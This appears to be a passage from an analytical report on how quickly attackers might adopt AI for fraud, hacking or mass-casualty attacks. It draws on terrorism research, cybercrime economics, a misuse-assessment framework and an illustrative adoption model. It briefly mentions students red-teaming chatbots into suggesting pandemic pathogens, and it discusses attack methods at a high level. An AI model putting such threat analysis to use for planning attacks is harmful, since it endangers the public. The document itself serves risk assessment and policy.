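Developers can test what a model does before they release it, and price, safeguards, skill, partners and materials affect who can use it. But we can't tell from any of this how many people want to cause harm, know that AI could help, or would choose AI over a gun or a stolen password.

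Fraud appeals to many people who want money, but few violent groups have tried to kill as many people as possible. Most terrorists have wanted publicity and support, as Dolnik (2006) explains in *Tactical and Technological Innovation in Terrorist Campaigns*. A massacre could cost them sympathisers and make a government more determined to destroy them. Dolnik found only two attackers who had ever killed anyone with a chemical or biological warfare agent: Aum Shinrikyo and whoever sent the American anthrax letters.

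Attackers can also be badly informed about what works. A weapons manual from the South-East Asian group Jemaah Islamiyah credited hydrogen cyanide with killing people on a Japanese railway. Dolnik points out that Aum tried that gas six times and killed nobody with it.

Even a simple method can go largely unused for decades. Dolnik was surprised that so few terrorists had driven vehicles into crowds, which took little preparation and could kill as many people as a suicide bombing. There had been examples since at least 1971, but such attacks became common in Europe only in the mid-2010s. In July 2016, a man driving a lorry killed 86 people in Nice. Lorries hadn't become much easier to obtain or drive, but propaganda and news coverage had probably given more people the idea. A chatbot could shorten this kind of delay only for people who think to ask it.

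### Why isn't everyone hacked every day?

In 2011 about two billion people used the internet, and most of them ignored most security advice. In one survey, 90% reused passwords. Yet fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked in a year. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) tried to explain why so many careless people were unharmed.

Internet users far outnumber attackers, so most criminals try the same method on huge numbers of strangers. They pay for every attempt and earn money only from the ones that work. An attack that would succeed against some people can therefore lose money overall, and careful users protect careless ones by lowering the average return. Security experts often compare a defence to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, which makes sense when one determined attacker faces one victim.

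Florêncio and Herley give the example of a thief who could get into a few bank accounts by knowing the name of the owner's dog. Suppose this works on one person in 1,000 and each account yields $500. The average gain is 50 cents a person, so a thief who spends $2 to find each name loses an average of $1.50 a person. But if AI can find the names for five cents each, the thief makes an average of 45 cents a person, or $450,000 from a million people.

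The thief would still have 1,000 bank accounts to empty. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves use money mules, people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form the bank can't recover. According to Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, a mule can be used for one or two transactions. The thief would need at least 500 mules, which AI doesn't supply.

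Herley also separates attacks that scale from attacks that don't. Sending a deceptive email to twice as many people takes hardly any more work, but researching twice as many victims takes about twice the work. Most types of attack involve some work on each victim, so attackers have to choose victims well. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and an attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, the attacker must find a visible trait that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. In an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that such attacks are profitable only if wealth is both visible and concentrated in a few people.

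AI could weaken both limits, because it can research a victim cheaply and may be better at guessing who will pay. Herley acknowledges that the profit constraint disappears if attacks cost nothing or the gain is infinite. The constraint also doesn't apply to attackers who don't need to make money, such as a terrorist or a jealous former partner. Florêncio and Herley leave out attackers who want revenge or fame, and those who are after one particular victim.

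### Attackers who avoid work

Profit-seeking attackers may also ignore a new method because the old one still works. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, argue that an exploit costs a lot to develop but very little to keep using. The old exploit works on fewer machines as organisations install patches, but the attacker should switch only when the extra income from a new exploit covers the cost of developing it.

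Herley cites a market in which criminals paid $100 to $180 for every thousand infected computers in developed countries. At those prices, a new exploit that reached an extra 50,000 machines would be worth $5,000 to $9,000. An attacker who had to spend $20,000 developing it would do better to keep using the old one. If AI cut that cost to $1,000, switching at once would be profitable.

Allodi and colleagues tested the theory on attacks that Symantec's security software recorded on more than a million computers for up to three years. They compared pairs of attacks on similar machines. The later attack was more likely to exploit a new flaw than the old one only after about 800 days. Even when the attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% of pairs used the same exploit.

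These figures are consistent with the evidence that, by 2023, somebody exploited new flaws within five days on average. That average measures the first use of each flaw, while Allodi and colleagues measured how attackers behave in general.

They also found that attackers rarely developed a second exploit for the same version of a program. The one clear exception involved two flaws in Internet Explorer 7. The exploit for one was essentially a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other, so the second took almost no work. This is only one case, but it suggests that attackers are less conservative when a new method takes so little effort.

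The delays may also have been long because only a few people had the skill to write reliable exploits, or because attackers had trouble finding suppliers. AI that writes exploits could shorten the delay in either case. The data date from 2013 or earlier, so they describe attackers who had no such help. The AI agents of autumn 2026 mostly made it easier to find known weaknesses, which would suit a work-averse attacker.

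### Familiar weapons

The terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman has long described terrorists as radical in their politics but conservative in their methods. Dolnik's history mostly supports this. Irish bombers used clocks to set off explosives in the 1870s, and simple fuses and kitchen clocks still dominated a century later. Dolnik concluded that groups improved old methods far more often than they invented new ones, and repeated this conclusion in *Terrorist Innovation* (2016).

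A group that wants to kill as many people as possible has little reason to experiment with new weapons. In 2003 a man set fire to a subway train in South Korea with a carton of petrol, and 192 people died. The attack cost about $3 and killed many times more people than Aum's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Dolnik therefore asks why anybody who wanted mass casualties would spend a fortune on an unfamiliar weapon that might kill its makers, when they could attack more often with weapons that work.

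Dolnik answers that some groups are emotionally or ideologically attached to a weapon, or to innovation itself. In a comparison of four groups, this attachment was the best predictor of which ones would innovate. Aum's fascination with advanced technology led it to chemical and biological weapons. The Greek group November 17 was attached to one model of pistol and remained conservative in its methods for most of its 27 years. Four groups are too few to establish a general rule, although Dolnik also draws on many other examples.

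The groups most interested in unusual weapons also tended to be worse at making them work. Dolnik attributes this partly to the difficulty of the weapons they chose and partly to experts who, as in Aum, were eager to please their leader. A chatbot could give such a leader an independent opinion, or it could encourage the same bad ideas.

Attackers who rely on familiar methods can still do terrible harm. Experts examined seven cases, from the airline hijackings of 1968 to the London bombings of 2005, for *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect* (Rasmussen and Hafez, 2010). They concluded that terrorists usually innovate by combining earlier methods, often to get round new security measures. The attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, combined hijacking with suicide bombing.

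This suggests that most violent groups will first use AI to improve what they already do, as they have with propaganda. The few people who have used chatbots to plan bombings also chose ordinary explosives. But existing groups' long record of caution is weak evidence of how a new group will behave. Aum took only about three years to move to biological agents, and Dolnik warns that a dangerous group may not commit lesser attacks first. Rasmussen and Hafez report that the experts were pessimistic about spotting such innovations in advance.

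### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein, of Georgetown University, and Sastry, of OpenAI, propose a way to judge how likely a particular misuse is. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, take an AI system and a harmful use and ask three questions:

| Stage | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can the system do this at all? | Testers try to misuse it |
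| Performance | How well does it do it, and is it better than the alternatives? | Benchmarks, experiments and cost estimates |
| Observed use | Do people use it for this in practice? | Developers' monitoring, investigations and incident databases |

One successful test is enough to establish plausibility, but a failed test proves little because a better prompt, extra tools or further training may bring out an ability that the testers missed. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem.

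Performance is closer to what an attacker would consider, because it includes reliability, cost and ease of use. In one exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students got chatbots to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic, with instructions for making them. Policymakers noticed the exercise, but it didn't compare chatbots with a search engine, so it couldn't show how much more the chatbots helped.

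In a field experiment, researchers sent letters, some written by people and some by AI, to 7,132 American state legislators. The legislators answered the AI letters only a few percent less often. Someone could therefore use AI to fake public opinion, though the experiment didn't show that anybody was doing so.

At the last stage, Goldstein and Sastry ask who uses the system, exactly what they use it for, and how often. Forecasters can get both the use and the user wrong. In the 1980s, American officials feared that publishing the source code for encryption would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. Instead, the threat came from criminals who used encryption to hide from the police.

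AI agents that break into networks have passed all three stages, though nobody knows how often attackers use them. The use of AI to make a biological virus is not known to have passed all three. Models could plausibly help in mid-2025, but the trial with 153 beginners found no clear improvement in performance, and there is no known attack with a virus made this way.

The framework is less useful for catastrophes, because waiting to observe use could mean waiting for the disaster. It also covers only the misuses that somebody has thought to ask about. If no use has been observed, people may have hidden it well, or the model may have fallen just short of what they needed and the next one may not.

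### When inconvenience was the defence

Attackers' reluctance to work stops protecting potential victims once attacks become easy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Levels of Friction* that many institutions depend on certain behaviour being annoying to carry out. He ranks activities from automatic, through easy, annoying and increasingly illegal, to physically impossible. AI turns many annoying activities into easy ones.

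Job applications, for example, used to take enough effort that employers could read the ones they received. AI now lets people send so many that public job listings in software have become almost useless. Shops can assume that most refund requests are honest because asking takes effort, but that assumption may not hold once AI can do the asking.

Mowshowitz applies the same reasoning to fraud, blackmail and even catastrophic attacks. A complete defence against a sufficiently determined attacker is impractical, so people rely on making an attack too much trouble. This is a less comforting version of Florêncio and Herley's finding. If careless people are safe mainly because robbing them isn't worth the effort, they are the most exposed when robbing them gets easier.

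People may take a long time to notice that something has become easy, and then change their behaviour quickly. A year with few attacks after a new capability appears is therefore weak evidence that attackers have no use for it. In 2026, software makers issued record numbers of patches for months before Britain reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

The best evidence that convenience creates new users comes from weakly motivated people. Mowshowitz's main example is sports betting in the United States, which rose sharply once people could bet on their phones and saw adverts everywhere. Grok's users made far more sexualised images once the tool was familiar and a request looked like a joke.

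It is harder to believe that many people would commit mass murder if it were more convenient. Inconvenience did little to deter Aum, and the obstacles to a biological attack are much more than inconveniences. But the number of attackers could rise sharply even if few people would be swayed by convenience. Suppose that ten people would spend years on such an attack, and another 990 would attempt it only if it took a weekend. A tool that reduced the work to a weekend would increase the number of attackers a hundredfold without changing anyone's wishes. No current AI model reduces laboratory work that much.

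### The fastest of many

National output depends on how quickly typical businesses adopt AI, but a catastrophe may need only the fastest attacker. A simple model shows how far ahead of the typical attacker the fastest one can be. It is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from data. Suppose that n people or groups want to carry out an attack, that a capability becomes available to all of them on the same day, and that their adoption lags are independent of one another. If F(t) is the chance that a given lag is shorter than t, the chance that nobody has adopted by time t is

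(1 − F(t))^n

The median time to the first adopter is the time at which this equals one half, so

F(t) = 1 − 0.5^(1/n)

Suppose also that the lags follow a lognormal distribution (their logarithms follow a bell curve). Let the median lag be five years and sigma, the standard deviation of the logarithm, be 1. About two thirds of the lags then fall between 22 months and 13.6 years. With 100 attackers, F(t) has to reach only 0.69%, which happens after about five months.

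The last column of the table adds a bottleneck of three years that every attacker has to wait through before their own lag begins.

| Number of attackers | Median time to first adopter | With a shared three-year bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 8 years |
| 10 | 13 months | 49 months |
| 100 | 5 months | 41 months |
| 1,000 | 2.5 months | 38.5 months |

With 1,000 attackers, the first adopts after 2.5 months, when a survey of the whole group would find that the other 999 hadn't. The first user can therefore appear very early even if adoption is slow on average.

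Having more attackers doesn't shorten the bottleneck. Even a million would have to wait three years if they all needed, say, a laboratory process that nobody could speed up. So a safeguard that made every attacker wait an extra year would delay the first of 1,000 by the full year, whereas one that doubled each attacker's own lag would delay the first by only 2.5 months, because that attacker's lag was so short to begin with.

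But the bottleneck has to be one that nobody can avoid. If ten of the 1,000 attackers already have what the others are waiting for, the median time to the first adopter falls from 38.5 months to about 13. A laboratory employee with access to a pathogen could be one of those ten. Similarly, screening by most DNA companies is not a shared bottleneck if attackers can find the ones that don't screen.

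### What breaks the model

The results depend on the fastest few attackers, about whom there is almost no evidence. If sigma is 0.5 instead of 1, the median lag is still five years, but the first of 1,000 attackers takes about a year instead of 2.5 months. Historical lags can't be used to determine which sigma is more accurate, because researchers know much less about groups that considered a weapon and never used it than about groups that used one.

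Real lags are also correlated, since attackers wait for the same models, read the same news and copy one another. If half of the variation in the logarithm of the lags is common to everybody, the first of 1,000 attackers adopts after about six months. If all of it is common, they all adopt together, typically after five years, and extra attackers don't make the first attack come any sooner. Correlation usually delays the first attack but shortens the time between it and the next ones. Hackers' rapid adoption of Artex fit this pattern, because one release made AI-assisted break-ins easier for everyone at once.

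The number of attackers is even harder to estimate, because few people have both the motive and the skill. In a hypothetical country of 100 million people, suppose one person in 100,000 wants to kill thousands and one in 10,000 has the skill to do it. If the two traits are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1. The true figure may be lower, since people with advanced training often have careers and families to lose. If AI gave the skill to one person in 100, the expected number would rise to ten. Amodei's fear about the disturbed loner is essentially that AI will increase the number of capable attackers (n) in this way, which could raise the risk of a catastrophe more than making any existing attacker faster.

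Groups can also combine motive and skill, as Aum did when a leader who wanted an apocalypse recruited scientists. They may need very few experts. The British Army estimated in 1985 that the Provisional IRA relied on four or five master bomb makers, and Dolnik credits Hamas's early suicide bombings largely to a single engineer. AI that could replace one such expert would help groups that lack only that expertise.

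The first user may also fail. If each of 1,000 attackers has a 10% chance of success, they are roughly equivalent to 100 attackers who always succeed, and the median time to the first success is about five months. With a 1% chance, it is nearly 14 months. With a one in 10,000 chance, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them ever succeeds, so whether any attack succeeds matters more than when. The fastest attackers may also be less likely than average to succeed, because skipping tests is one way to be fast.

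Attackers can learn what went wrong from a failed attack, but the attempt can also alert the police. Rasmussen and Hafez report that before a major attack, authorities often failed to investigate such early attempts thoroughly. For example, nobody tested the samples that police took at Aum's building in 1993 until years after the subway attack.
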